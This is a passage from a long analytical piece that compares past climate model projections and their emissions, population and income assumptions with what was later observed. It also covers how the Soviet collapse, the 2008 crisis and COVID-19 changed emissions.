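The "business as usual" projection in the IPCC's first report was also too warm. Its skill score of 0.63 corresponds to an overshoot of about 37%. Hausfather and colleagues found that its forcing grew 55% too fast. The same division as before (1.37 / 1.55) gives a factor of about 0.88 for the climate response, so the 1990 model, if anything, warmed slightly too little per unit of forcing.

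David Frame and Dáithí Stone had tested the same projection differently in 2012. *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming* (dana1981, 2012), a Skeptical Science post, describes their method. They took a simple climate model comparable to the one behind the 1990 forecast, gave it similar settings, and ran it with the greenhouse gas forcing measured since 1990. A second run also included the effects of the sun and airborne particles. Rerunning a model is better than dividing by forcing because the model calculates the delay in warming caused by the ocean, but this approach requires rebuilding the old model.

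With the actual greenhouse gases, the rerun came close to the observed warming of about 0.39 °C from 1990 to 2011. Frame and Stone also estimated how far temperature might have drifted without any change in forcing, using 587 simulated 21-year periods. In nine out of ten, the drift was within about 0.19 °C in either direction, so it was very unlikely to explain the warming. But the observed warming was uncertain by 0.20 °C in either direction, so a model with half the sensitivity would have been hard to rule out. Frame and Stone acknowledged that the 1990 forecasters may to some degree have been right for the wrong reasons.

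The post puts the growth of greenhouse gases about 20% below business as usual, a much smaller gap than the 55% overestimate in Hausfather and colleagues. The post's figure covers only greenhouse gases up to about 2011, while the 55% figure covers all human forcing up to 2017, including cooling from air pollution, which the 1990 projection ignored.

The causes were mixed here too. The post names the Montreal Protocol and the collapse of the Soviet Union. A reader's comment also points out an error in the physics. The 1990 report calculated forcing by multiplying the logarithm of the CO2 increase by 6.3, and later work lowered the multiplier to 5.35. The old formula therefore overstates forcing by 18% for any given rise in CO2. Dividing only by the forcing ratio would wrongly attribute this error to assumptions about the future.

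### Exxon's projections

Oil company scientists were also making projections in those years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected 16 of them from company memos and scientific papers dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 with their own models, usually with academic partners, and copied the other four from outside work. The paper applied the two tests from the 2020 study. Ten of the 16 projections were consistent with observations on warming over time, and 12 were consistent on warming per unit of forcing. The average skill score was 67% on both tests.

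One paper in the collection comes close to a controlled test of physics against assumptions. In 1985 Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery ran a model with high, central and low paths for CO2. The central path matched warming over time almost perfectly, with a skill of 99%. The high path scored only 28%, because CO2 did not rise that fast. When warming is measured per unit of forcing, the high path scored 92% and the central one 89%. The model had the physics about right, but a reader in 1985 who believed the high path would have expected far too much warming.

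An internal Exxon projection from 1982 showed the opposite pattern. It scored 82% on warming over time but 37% on warming per unit of forcing, much like Mitchell's projection.

The correction for forcing helps less here than the move from 10 to 12 suggests, because several of the 16 projections are variants of one graph. When each graph or table is counted once, the correction lowers the number of consistent results from ten out of 12 to nine. One likely reason is that where a document gave only CO2, Supran and colleagues calculated its forcing from CO2 alone. They justify this by saying that CO2 forcing and total human forcing have been about equal over the past 150 years, because the effects of other warming gases and cooling pollution have cancelled out. But Nic Lewis, an independent climate researcher, points out in a comment published with McKitrick's critique that total forcing has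 grown more than 50% faster than CO2 forcing since 1970. A CO2-only figure is therefore too small for the decades in question and makes the implied TCR look too high, which is the direction of all three failures.

Supran and colleagues used the same formula and estimates of real forcing, so the Exxon results are not an independent check on the method. They do widen the sample beyond academic and government models.

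### Objections

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, objected in the comments below Gavin Schmidt's 2019 post that the Hansen forecasts "ran hot". He also repeated an older complaint that Hansen's and the IPCC's successive predictions were inconsistent with one another and so could not all be right. The complaint is correct for unconditional forecasts, and Hansen's Scenario B would have failed as one. But conditional projections can differ in their warming and all be right about the climate, provided they assumed different forcing.

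Lewis applied his point about CO2 to the 1970s models, arguing that if they included only CO2 and still matched the observed warming, their climate response must have been more than 50% too strong. This criticism is fair, and Hausfather and colleagues report high implied TCRs for the same models. The early successes therefore deserve somewhat less credit, but the criticism doesn't apply to Hansen's 1988 model or the later IPCC projections, which included other gases.

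McKitrick's objection about natural events matters more for the modern projections. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the early part of the comparison period, and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, heated the end of it. Both steepen the observed trend and make any projection that was too warm look more accurate. McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, had already called 2017 a misleading end date for this reason. When McKitrick removed volcanoes and El Niño statistically, the observed trend for 1988–2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Scenario B, at 0.28, was then 87% too warm. Dividing by the forcing excess would leave a factor of 1.47 for the climate response, which is no longer a small error. Scenario C, at 0.12, was the closest match.

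Later data weaken that match. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, with temperatures up to 2025, puts the observed trend since 1984 at 0.23 °C per decade, against 0.29 for Scenario B and 0.15 for Scenario C. Scenario B's overestimate has shrunk to about 26%. The adjustment also made little difference for projections that began after Pinatubo. In McKitrick's own figures, the trend from 1995 is 0.19 °C per decade with or without it.

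McKitrick's statistical objection is harder to settle. In his tests, temperature fluctuates around a fixed trend line, while forcing drifts upward without returning to one. Regressing one on the other can therefore give error bars that are far too narrow. He instead regressed the year-to-year changes in temperature on the year-to-year changes in forcing. The models still did not differ significantly from observations, but the uncertainty was so wide that the real world's TCR could have been zero or negative. He concluded that the records are too short to evaluate climate models this way.

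Differencing removes the slow rise in temperature, where the effect of forcing appears, and leaves year-to-year changes that are mostly El Niño and other noise. McKitrick acknowledges that the method "wipes out a lot of information". The energy balance equation also gives a physical reason to expect temperature to follow forcing, which a test on 30 data points can't overturn. His criticism is still a reason not to read much into the precise error bars, and therefore not to treat 14 out of 17 as an exact score.

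McKitrick also pointed to a graph in the study's supplement in which most old projections had too much CO2, some by as much as 40 parts per million. In 2025 a US Department of Energy report that he co-wrote cited the same graph as evidence that the IPCC's scenarios run high. Hausfather replied in The Climate Brink's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research* that the older models more often had too little total forcing than too much, because most of those from before the mid-1980s included no greenhouse gases other than CO2. Both statements are true, because a projection can have too much CO2 but too little total forcing, and total forcing drives temperature.

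### The record warmth since 2023

The 2020 study stops at 2017, and the years since have included the warmest on record. *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather's December 2025 article in The Climate Brink, extends the comparison for three generations of CMIP models. Each generation used measured forcing up to a certain year and a middle scenario after that.

| Models | Scenario, and when it takes over | Against observed warming since 1970 | Against the most recent decades |
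|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | SRES A1B, from 2001 | About right | Too slow |
| CMIP5 | RCP4.5, from 2006 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| CMIP6, all models | SSP2-4.5, from about 2015 | About 23% too fast | About right |
| CMIP6, without the most and least sensitive models | SSP2-4.5, from about 2015 | Close to CMIP5 | Within the range |

Over the last 15 years the world warmed at about 0.4 °C per decade. Observed warming exceeds the range of the CMIP3 models for trends starting in the early 2000s or later, and exceeds nearly all the CMIP5 models for the past 18 years. Hausfather expects the gap to narrow, because the 15-year period began with a strong La Niña, which cools the globe, and ended just after an El Niño, which warms it. He and others estimate the human-caused rate at about 0.27 °C per decade. From 1998 to 2012 the world warmed more slowly than the models projected, but that gap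 largely vanished afterwards.

Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf (2026) removed the effects of volcanoes, El Niño and changes in the sun from the temperature record up to 2024, much as McKitrick had done for the earlier period, and found a significant acceleration in warming. PIK's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* (2026) dates it to about 2015. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, notes that the unadjusted record shows no detectable acceleration, and that the filtering is imperfect in ways the significance tests don't account for. Warming also accelerates in the CMIP6 models whose transient climate response (TCR) is in the likely range. Their average trend rises from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, though individual runs vary so much that the ranges for the two periods overlap.

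These newer checks all compare warming over time, so we can't tell from them which link is at fault. Lenssen lists several ways the real forcing has departed from the scenarios: new rules cut sulphur from ship fuel, China cleaned up its air, and the Hunga Tonga volcano erupted in 2022. If a scenario kept the cooling sulphur pollution too long, its models would run cool in the 2020s even with perfect physics. RealClimate's correction of the CMIP5 runs for updated forcing is about 0.1 °C in 2022, which is large enough to matter in these comparisons.

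Pollution particles, or aerosols, are the weakest point of the method. Greenhouse gas concentrations are well measured, but nobody knows precisely how much sunlight aerosols have blocked. Forcing estimates also change, and Farago, McBride and colleagues (2025) examined how the IPCC's latest revisions to greenhouse gas and aerosol forcing alter estimates of climate sensitivity. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue that the climate is highly sensitive and that aerosol cooling was still increasing between 1970 and 2005. If they are right, the real forcing grew more slowly than in most estimates, and each unit of it caused more warming.

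If real forcing grew 20% less than Hausfather and colleagues assumed, the real world's implied TCR would be 25% higher, and many of the models that now pass would be too insensitive. The forcing excess in Hansen's Scenario B would rise from 27% to 59%, and the factor attributed to the climate response would drop from 1.21 to 0.97. The projection's temperature error would stay the same, but its forcing assumptions would now account for all of it.

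Even the longest of these comparisons covers little more than half the time between now and 2100, and most cover about 30 years. An error of half a percentage point a year in economic growth raises annual emissions by 16% after 30 years, but total emissions over the period by only 8%, which is too little to distinguish from the noise in a temperature record. So these comparisons mostly don't test the kind of error that matters most for 2100, and the economic assumptions need checking directly.

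## Past population, income and energy assumptions checked against the record

In December 2020, two teams published direct checks of the assumptions behind the IPCC's scenarios, comparing different scenarios over different periods. They largely agree on the most recent scenarios, but their overall results seem to conflict. Burgess and colleagues concluded that baseline scenarios (those with no climate policy, or no new climate policy) had projected too much economic growth and CO2. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, found no systematic error in either direction, with emissions since 1990 fairly close to the middle of the scenario ranges.

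### Baseline scenarios since 2005

Burgess and colleagues used the baseline scenarios in the databases for the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. For each Kaya factor, they calculated the growth error (projected minus observed growth) from 2005, when most of the scenarios begin. The projected rates run to 2020 and the observed ones to 2017, the latest year with data.

Pedersen and colleagues also had to match the measure of GDP, because the fifth-assessment database uses market exchange rates and the SSP database uses purchasing power parity (PPP). They report that world GDP grew by 2.8% a year between 1990 and 2018 at market rates and by 3.4% at PPP. Mixing the two measures could therefore produce a growth error of 0.6 percentage points from the units alone.

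Energy-related CO2 emissions grew more slowly from 2005 to 2017 than in 83% of the fifth-assessment baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines. The table compares the baselines with the record on each factor.

| Kaya factor | Projected growth compared with actual growth |
|---|---|
| Population | Close |
| Income per person | Too high in most fifth-assessment baselines for every region except Asia, and in all SSP baselines for every region |
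| Energy intensity | Close for the world; mostly too high for the OECD and too low for Latin America, the Middle East and Africa |
| Carbon intensity | Slightly too high, except for Asia in the SSP baselines |

The comparison is a little unfair to the baselines, since governments did adopt some climate policies. But such policies mainly affect energy intensity and carbon intensity, so they can hardly explain the shortfall in income per person, which was the main source of error.

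The financial crisis explains only part of that shortfall. When Burgess and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the growth error nearly vanished in OECD countries but changed little in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. In developing regions, income growth fell short by roughly one to three percentage points a year. Burgess and colleagues point to events such as the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. Buhaug and Vestby had already objected in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2019) that the SSPs assume poor countries will catch up with rich ones without major disruptions, an assumption that doesn't match the developing world's past.

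The regional results also bear on the exchange-rate dispute over whether errors in income and energy intensity offset each other. In Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, the baselines had too much income growth and too little growth in energy intensity, by similar amounts. Energy use per person was therefore closer to the truth than either factor. For the world as a whole, though, energy intensity was about right while income was too high, so nothing offset the income error. (The good global figure for energy intensity itself hides errors in opposite directions, perhaps because energy-hungry industries moved from rich countries to poorer ones.)

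This is a narrower test of the SSPs than it looks, because their growth rates up to 2018 came largely from forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Those forecasts have tended to be too high, partly because recessions lower growth more than booms raise it. The error therefore reflects the IMF's forecasts more than the economic models behind the income figures for 2100. The match on population is also less impressive than it seems, because at least five of the 12 years in the test had already passed when the projections were made. KC, Dhakad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* that the original SSP demographers started from 2010 and used data up to 2012.

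Burgess and colleagues also compared the baselines with International Energy Agency projections to 2040. Agreement on income means little, because the agency relies on IMF forecasts too. The two sets of projections differ most clearly in carbon intensity, because the baselines assume much more coal.

### What it would take to catch up

A shortfall in growth up to 2020 need not last until 2100. Burgess and colleagues calculated how fast income per person would have to grow to return to each baseline:

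growth needed to catch up by 2040 = projected growth for 2020–2040 + 0.75 × E

growth needed to catch up by 2100 = projected growth for 2020–2100 + (3/16) × E

The multipliers (15/20 and 15/80) spread 15 years of error over the 20 years left until 2040 or the 80 years left until 2100. Suppose a baseline had income growing 3% a year until 2020, but it actually grew 2%. E is then one percentage point, and projected income for 2020 is 16% too high. If the baseline has income growing 2.5% a year from 2020 to 2040, actual growth would have to be 3.25% a year to catch up by 2040. If the baseline averages 2% a year from 2020 to 2100, actual growth would have to be 2.19% a year to catch up by 2100.

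In the worst regions, where projected growth was too high by three percentage points a year, catching up with the projections by 2040 would take an extra 2.25 points of growth a year, while catching up by 2100 would take 0.56. Burgess and colleagues think the gap is unlikely to close by 2040. In Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and the former Soviet Union, closing it by then would take growth near or above the top of the ranges in the scenarios and a survey of economists. They think every region could catch up by 2100 but doubt that it will happen, citing ageing populations, debt, future crises and climate damage, which the baselines leave out.

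Even if incomes later catch up with a forecast, total CO2 emissions stay below it because people emitted less in the meantime. The following estimates use the earlier worked example of 3,000 billion tonnes of CO2 over 75 years. They assume that income growth was one percentage point below the forecast until 2020 and that the other Kaya factors had no errors. If incomes then close the gap evenly by 2100, warming is about 0.09 °C below the forecast. If growth returns to the projected rate but incomes never make up the lost ground, warming is 0.19 °C below. If growth stays one point too low every year until 2100, warming is 0.53 °C below.

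The growth already lost therefore matters much less for 2100 than whether forecasters keep overestimating growth. Twelve years that include a global financial crisis are weak evidence of whether they will.

### Four generations of scenarios since 1990

In 2006, Van Vuuren and O'Neill checked only the SRES scenarios, and only for 1990 to 2000. Pedersen and colleagues later tested a longer period and four generations of scenarios, from SA90 to the RCPs and SSPs. They compared the scenarios' growth rates for CO2, population, GDP and energy with what happened, mostly using marker scenarios, the few that developers choose to represent each storyline.

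CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2018, from about 23 to 37 billion tonnes. Pedersen and colleagues call this a medium-high path. It falls within the ranges of IS92, SRES and the SSP baselines, but after 2000 emissions narrowly passed the highest path in SA90. That path assumed growth of 1.7% a year from 1985 to 2020, and the actual rate over that period was about 1.8%.

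This is a good record for scenarios written up to three decades earlier, especially since nobody offered them as forecasts. Some of the success came from errors that cancelled. IS92 and SRES had too little emissions growth outside the OECD, and most scenarios had too much growth within it. One possible reason is that manufacturing moved to China and other developing countries faster than the modellers assumed. The scenarios count emissions where goods are produced, so when a factory moves, its emissions are counted in the new country. Counting them where goods are consumed would add 1.3 tonnes of CO2 per person in the United States and 1.4 in the European Union.

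The energy mix in IS92 was also wrong. Its scenarios had non-fossil energy growing by 2.8–4.9% a year, but it grew by 1.7%, the same rate as fossil energy, so the fossil share of the world's energy stayed at around 82%. Changes in how statisticians count hydro and nuclear power may account for some of the gap between projected and actual growth. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that models can match the totals without capturing what drives them, and that a good record so far is weak evidence of future accuracy.

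### Why the two studies differ

The two teams come closest on the SSP baselines, the one group of scenarios that both tested over roughly the same years. Pedersen and colleagues also found that world GDP had grown more slowly than in any SSP baseline, and that recent emissions growth was at the low end of the SSP range. Their more favourable overall verdict depends on the older sets. (They are inconsistent about the regions. Their results section has the SSPs overestimating GDP growth outside the OECD and underestimating it inside, while their conclusion has it the other way round. The finding of Burgess and colleagues that the SSPs were too high everywhere supports half of each version.)

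The start year matters because emissions have grown at uneven rates. In *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues identify slow growth from 1992 to 1998, fast growth from 1999 to 2012 and slow growth again until 2018. A test that starts in 1990 covers all three periods, so the fast and slow years roughly balance. The SSP teams finished their work around the end of the fast period, and their baselines proved too high when growth slowed.

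The choice of scenarios also matters. Burgess and colleagues counted every baseline, while Pedersen and colleagues looked mainly at the markers. A marker set includes low and high storylines by design, so its range tends to be wide and actual outcomes usually fall inside it.

The two studies also measure success differently. If emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the fifth-assessment baselines, actual growth was at about the 17th percentile of those scenarios. That is well below the middle but still inside the range, so the same data can count as a miss by one study's measure and a hit by the other's. The percentile also isn't a probability, because the IPCC collects whatever scenarios modelling teams submit, and a team that submits ten variants of one high-growth scenario adds ten to the count.

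Between 2005 and 2020, people emitted 168 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 616 billion tonnes of CO2. Pedersen and colleagues note that this is close to the total in several high-emission scenarios, including RCP8.5. Warming depends on total emissions, but 15-year totals differ little between scenarios, so they are a weak test of which scenario is most accurate. If emissions grow by 2.6% a year instead of 1.7%, the total after 15 years is only about 7% larger.

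### Complaints in both directions

During the boom, researchers complained that the scenarios were too low. Raupach and others reported in 2007 that emissions were growing faster than even fossil-intensive SRES scenarios had projected, which they attributed to energy intensity no longer falling after decades of decline. Peters and others asked in 2013 whether the top of the RCP range was high enough. Castles and Henderson had complained in 2003, after the slow 1990s, that the scenarios were too high. Pedersen and colleagues recount both complaints.

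The table shows how misleading each period would have been as a guide to the next 30 years.

| Period | CO2 growth per year | Increase after 30 years at that rate | Criticism that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 0.6% | 20% | Scenarios too high |
| 1999–2012 | 2.6% | 116% | Scenarios too low |
| 2013–2018 | 0.8% | 27% | Scenarios too high |
| 1990–2018 | 1.7% | 66% | |

The scenario that people treated as a best guess changed with the growth rate. In the 1990s it was IS92a. According to Pedersen and colleagues, RCP8.5 could have served as the best guess between 2007 and 2013, but a few years later it looked far too high.

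Pretis and Roser (2017) studied emissions per unit of GDP and traced their surprising rise in the 2000s to unexpected economic growth in Asia and Eastern Europe. Growth in one part of the world can raise the global average even if every country emits less per unit of GDP. Suppose a rich region has a GDP of 75 and emits 0.3 units of CO2 per unit of GDP, while a poor region has a GDP of 25 and emits 1.0. The world average is 0.475. Over the next ten years, GDP grows 2% a year in the rich region and 8% a year in the poor one, and both cut their emissions per unit of GDP by a total of 5%. The world average rises to 0.53 because the poor region now produces a larger share of world GDP.

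A forecaster who was right about technology in every country could still be wrong about the world's emissions per unit of GDP by misjudging where growth would happen. In the global Kaya identity, this mistake would look like an error in energy or carbon intensity.

Emissions growth has slowed further since 2018. The Global Carbon Project, whose data Pedersen and colleagues used, estimated fossil CO2 emissions of 38.1 billion tonnes for 2025, which is a record but only about half a percent a year of growth over seven years. Emissions in this period have made both the highest and lowest of the old scenarios less plausible. The designers of the CMIP7 set cite recent emissions as one reason for dropping the highest path. The lowest, SSP1-1.9, had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. As a result, Hausfather finds, the new Very Low scenario has emissions of 310 billion tonnes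 of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 110 billion in SSP1-1.9. The slower growth may not last, since seven years is a short period and this one included a pandemic.

### The UN's population forecasts

Population has been much easier to forecast than income, at least for the world as a whole. In 1968 the United Nations projected 5.44 billion people for 1990, and the actual figure was 5.38 billion. In 2000 it projected slightly under 8 billion for 2020, and the actual figure was 7.8 billion. Both examples come from *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*, published by the campaign group Population Matters, but Our World in Data also finds that most of the UN's past projections were close. One of the poorer projections, from 1973, overestimated the population in 2000 by about 410 million, or nearly 7%.

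The errors in the population projections are small when expressed as annual growth rates. The 1968 projection was off by about 0.05 percentage points a year and the 1973 one by about 0.24, whereas projections of income growth in developing regions were off by one to three points. Population is fairly predictable 20 years ahead because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. A forecast for 2100 is harder because it depends on how many children people not yet born will have.

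The UN has lowered its population projection for 2100. Buettner (2020), in *World Population Prospects*, gives a median of 10.9 billion and a range of 9.4 to 12.7 billion. The UN's 2024 revision has population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank. The estimated chance of a peak this century changed even more, rising from around 30% a decade earlier to 80% in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024).

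More recent projections differ by more than 1.2 billion people only about three decades ahead. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a co-author expect world population to peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reported in August 2026 (*新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*). They analysed more than 200 countries and territories and found none where fertility had clearly stopped falling. The US Census Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026).

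SSP2, the storyline behind the Medium scenario, has 9.9 billion people in 2060, between these two figures. If the lower forecast is right and the shortfall from SSP2 grows evenly to 20% by 2100, warming would be roughly 0.14 °C lower, by the worked example's arithmetic. That is about a quarter of the effect of a one-point income error that lasts all century.

### The 2024 update of the SSPs

The SSP demographers raised their population projection for 2100 while the UN was lowering its own. Their SSP2 figure was 9.0 billion in the 2013 version, 9.3 billion in a 2018 version that never entered the main SSP database, and 9.9 billion in the 2024 update. The UN and SSP2 projections are now about 0.3 billion apart.

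KC and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. The world had about 2% more people in 2020 than the 2013 version had projected, and Africa had 6% more. They also revised the projections after 2020 because child mortality in Africa has fallen faster than expected and birth rates have fallen more slowly. Africa's projected population in 2100 rises from 2.6 to 3.55 billion, slightly more than the entire global increase. Pakistan's projection for 2100 is 57% higher, while India's is 11% lower and the United States' is 13% lower.

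These shifts between countries make the global population total a poor guide to emissions. The update adds about 930 million people in Africa and removes about 70 million in the United States and Canada. At today's annual rates of roughly one tonne of CO2 per person in Africa and 14 in North America, the effects on emissions almost cancel. By 2100 Africans will probably be richer and North Americans' energy cleaner, so the extra people would add more to emissions than today's rates suggest. Still, the CO2 from this revision probably adds less warming than the 0.07 °C estimated earlier.

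KC and colleagues found that SSP2 was the only storyline inside the 95% range of the UN's 2022 population forecast. SSP3, the basis for the High scenario in CMIP7, has 14.5 billion people in 2100. That population would be a serious weakness if High depended on it, but SSP5 led to similar emissions with only about half as many people.

Projected income per person in 2100 is 10–25% lower than previously projected in most of the storylines, and roughly unchanged in SSP3 and SSP4. A cut of that size equals a growth error of 0.12 to 0.33 percentage points a year from 2013 to 2100. It is also about as large as the income shortfall so far would suggest. If income growth falls one percentage point a year short for 15 years and then returns to the projected rate, income stays about 14% below the earlier projection.

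Total GDP in SSP2 barely changed, so models that calculate energy demand from total GDP would give much the same emissions as before. Emissions might change in models that calculate demand for heating or food per person.

Two groups produced new income projections. One is at the OECD, and Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024) describe its work in *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*. In the OECD model, each country's productivity moves towards its own frontier, and faster the further behind it is. They found that the old SSP2 growth rates had held up better in some regions than in others, giving the G7 countries and sub-Saharan Africa as examples. The other group is at IIASA, an Austrian research institute, and works with the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Slides published by IAMC (2024) describe its new projections of income per person as less optimistic on average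 in every storyline. The group now assumes less education, smaller productivity gains and slower catching up by poor countries.

Revisions to price data complicate comparisons of old and new income figures. Moving from the old PPP price scale to the new one multiplied measured income by about 1.3 in the United States, where the change is mostly inflation, but by about 2.5 in Ghana. The measured ratio between the two countries' incomes therefore fell by almost half, although real incomes had not changed. Researchers must adjust for such revisions before checking old income levels against new data, which is one reason the studies above compare growth rates instead.

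The update again takes its growth rates up to 2028 from short-term OECD and IMF forecasts, one of the practices that may have made the old projections too high. It also still leaves out future crises. In *Basic Drivers* (2025), the official page for the projections, IIASA warns that the figures for Afghanistan, Palestine, Syria and Venezuela assume no further shocks after 2020. Burgess and colleagues cited Syria and Venezuela as examples of upheavals that the earlier projections had missed.

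Regular updates, which Burgess and colleagues recommended, keep the scenarios close to reality but make long tests rarer. The CMIP7 scenarios match observed emissions up to 2023 and begin to differ from one another only after 2026. If the next generation of scenarios arrives in six or seven years, researchers will have had only a few years to compare the new growth assumptions with what happened.

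## What recessions, collapses and the pandemic did to emissions

The IPCC's 1990 scenarios did not include the collapse of the Soviet Union, its 2000 scenarios did not include the financial crisis of 2008–2009, and the 2013 SSPs did not include COVID-19. Each event made the scenarios' economic assumptions wrong suddenly and at a known date, so its effect on emissions is easier to see than the effect of growth that gradually departs from the assumptions.

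For a forecast of 2100, the size of the initial fall in emissions matters much less than what happens afterwards. Suppose emissions would otherwise stay at 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year for 70 years.

| Shock | Yearly emissions after 70 years (billion tonnes) | CO2 avoided in total (billion tonnes) | Warming avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dip for one year, then full recovery | 40 | 2 | 0.001 °C |
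| 5% drop that never recovers | 38 | 140 | 0.06 °C |
| Growth half a point a year slower | 28 | 440 | 0.2 °C |

The last column uses 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 0.1 °C per 180 billion tonnes. This is about a quarter higher, probably because it allows for gases other than CO2. With this figure, the permanent drop avoids 0.08 °C of warming and the slower growth avoids 0.24 °C.

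Slower growth has the largest effect by 2100, but it is hard to notice at first. Yearly emissions take ten years to fall 5% below the old path, and slower growth takes about 21 years to avoid as much CO2 in total as the permanent drop.

### Three shocks compared

One way to classify a real shock is to project emissions forward at the previous five years' growth rate and measure how far actual emissions fall below that path. The table does this with yearly fossil CO2 emissions from the Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The GDP figures are approximate.

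| | Soviet collapse | Financial crisis | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year before emissions fell | 1991 | 2008 | 2019 |
| Emissions growth in the previous five years | 2.5% a year | 3.0% a year | 0.9% a year |
| World GDP in the year of the fall | Still growing | −1% | −3% |
| World emissions in the year of the fall | −3.0% | −1.7% | −5.2% |
| World emissions in the next year | +1.0% | +5.7% | +4.9% |
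| First year above the old peak | 1995 | 2010 | 2022 |
| Gap below the old path after one year | 5.4% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Gap after three years | 8.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gap after five years | 8.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

(The later gaps in the Soviet column are probably about a point too large. Two minor categories in the data, flaring and "other", jump in 1990, which makes earlier growth look faster than it was.)

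The Soviet collapse comes closest to a permanent drop. Output in the former Soviet republics fell by roughly 40% during the 1990s, and their emissions fell by a similar share. They had produced about a sixth of the world's emissions, so this took around 7% off the world total, close to the gap in the table. World emissions then grew roughly parallel to the old path, and in 2008, after a decade of rapid growth in Asia, they were still about 10% below it. The paths stayed parallel partly by chance, because the Asian financial crisis of 1997 lowered the total and the Chinese boom raised it.

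Peters, Marland and colleagues attribute the fall in emissions in the early 1990s to political events and the economic slump rather than to structural changes in how people used energy (*Rapid growth in CO2 emissions after the 2008–2009 global financial crisis*, 2012). This seems incomplete for Russia. Its GDP had returned to its 1990 level by about 2007, but its emissions stayed well below theirs, so its economy had become less carbon-intensive. A forecaster in 1990 who had everything else right would have needed to lower projected world emissions permanently by about 7%. On a path of 40 billion tonnes a year, that would reduce warming by 0.09 °C after 70 years.

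### Why emissions rebounded so fast in 2010

The financial crisis appears to have reduced emissions only temporarily. Peters and colleagues give three reasons for the rebound. Energy prices eased quickly, which removed the pressure to use less fuel. Governments spent heavily to restore growth. Developing economies had also been growing by around 7% a year for a decade, and the crisis barely interrupted that growth. World emissions grew faster than GDP in 2010, so the world emitted more CO2 per dollar of GDP than in 2009.

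The global total hides a difference between rich and poor countries. Emissions in developed countries fell by 7.6% in 2009 and rose by only 3.4% in 2010, leaving them 4.5% below their 2008 level. In developing countries, emissions kept growing through the crisis, by 3.9% in 2009 and 7.6% in 2010. *The global CO2 emissions growth*, which breaks down the changes from 2008 to 2011, also attributes the rebound mainly to consumption and investment outside the OECD, where emissions per unit of output had stopped falling. A model could therefore have been nearly right about global emissions in 2011 while missing a lasting drop in rich countries.

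Peters and colleagues concluded that the crisis had barely affected the strong growth trend of the 2000s, though they thought it was too early to be sure the crisis was over. They expected emissions to grow by 3.1% in 2011, and emissions actually grew by 3.5%. Growth then slowed sharply, and by 2018 emissions were 15% below the pre-crisis path.

It is unclear how much of this gap the crisis caused. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a weaker world economy, cheaper renewable energy, more use of natural gas and climate policies slowed emissions growth after 2012. Of these, the weak economy is the most plausible after-effect of the crisis. The crisis would have looked like a temporary dip in 2011, but by 2018 it could have been seen as a change in the growth rate.

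### The pandemic and temperature

In 2020 emissions fell by more than GDP did, mainly because people travelled less. Emissions from oil fell by 11%, which made up nearly three quarters of the total drop, while emissions from coal fell by 3% and from gas by less than 1%. Coal emissions were back above their 2019 level by 2021, but oil emissions didn't pass theirs until 2024.

World emissions in 2024 were only half a percent below the pre-pandemic path. The size of that gap depends on the years used to draw the path, because emissions had stagnated in 2015 and 2016. A path based on growth from 2016 to 2019 gives a gap of nearly 4%, which would make the pandemic's effect look more like a small, lasting drop.

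The fall in emissions during the pandemic has a negligible effect on temperature. In the summer of 2020, climate scientists modelled it with FaIR, the emulator behind the 2.9 °C forecast for the Medium scenario. They assumed that two thirds of the June 2020 reduction would last until the end of 2021 and that emissions would return to normal by the end of 2022. Under these assumptions, they estimated a cooling of about 0.01 °C by 2030, give or take 0.005 °C. At first, lower emissions of nitrogen oxides had a cooling effect because they reduced ozone, a greenhouse gas, but a fall of roughly a fifth in sulphur dioxide emissions had a warming effect because it removed some of the haze that reflects sunlight.

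The recovery was faster than they assumed. Total emissions from 2020 to 2024 were 4.2 billion tonnes of CO2 below the 2014–2019 trend, enough to reduce warming by about 0.002 °C. The shortfall in 2020 alone would have lowered the CO2 concentration by at most 0.3 parts per million. Friedlingstein and colleagues report that the concentration rose by 3.7 parts per million in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025, a difference due mainly to El Niño. Because natural variation hides the pandemic's effect on the atmosphere, the pandemic is a poor test of climate physics, although it was a large test of economic assumptions.

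In the same simulations, the recovery could affect warming much more than the lockdowns did. A recovery built on clean energy, with less investment in fossil fuels, could have avoided 0.3 °C of warming by 2050. But the strongest version of that recovery required greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 to be more than 50% below the baseline, and by 2022 CO2 emissions had passed their 2019 peak.

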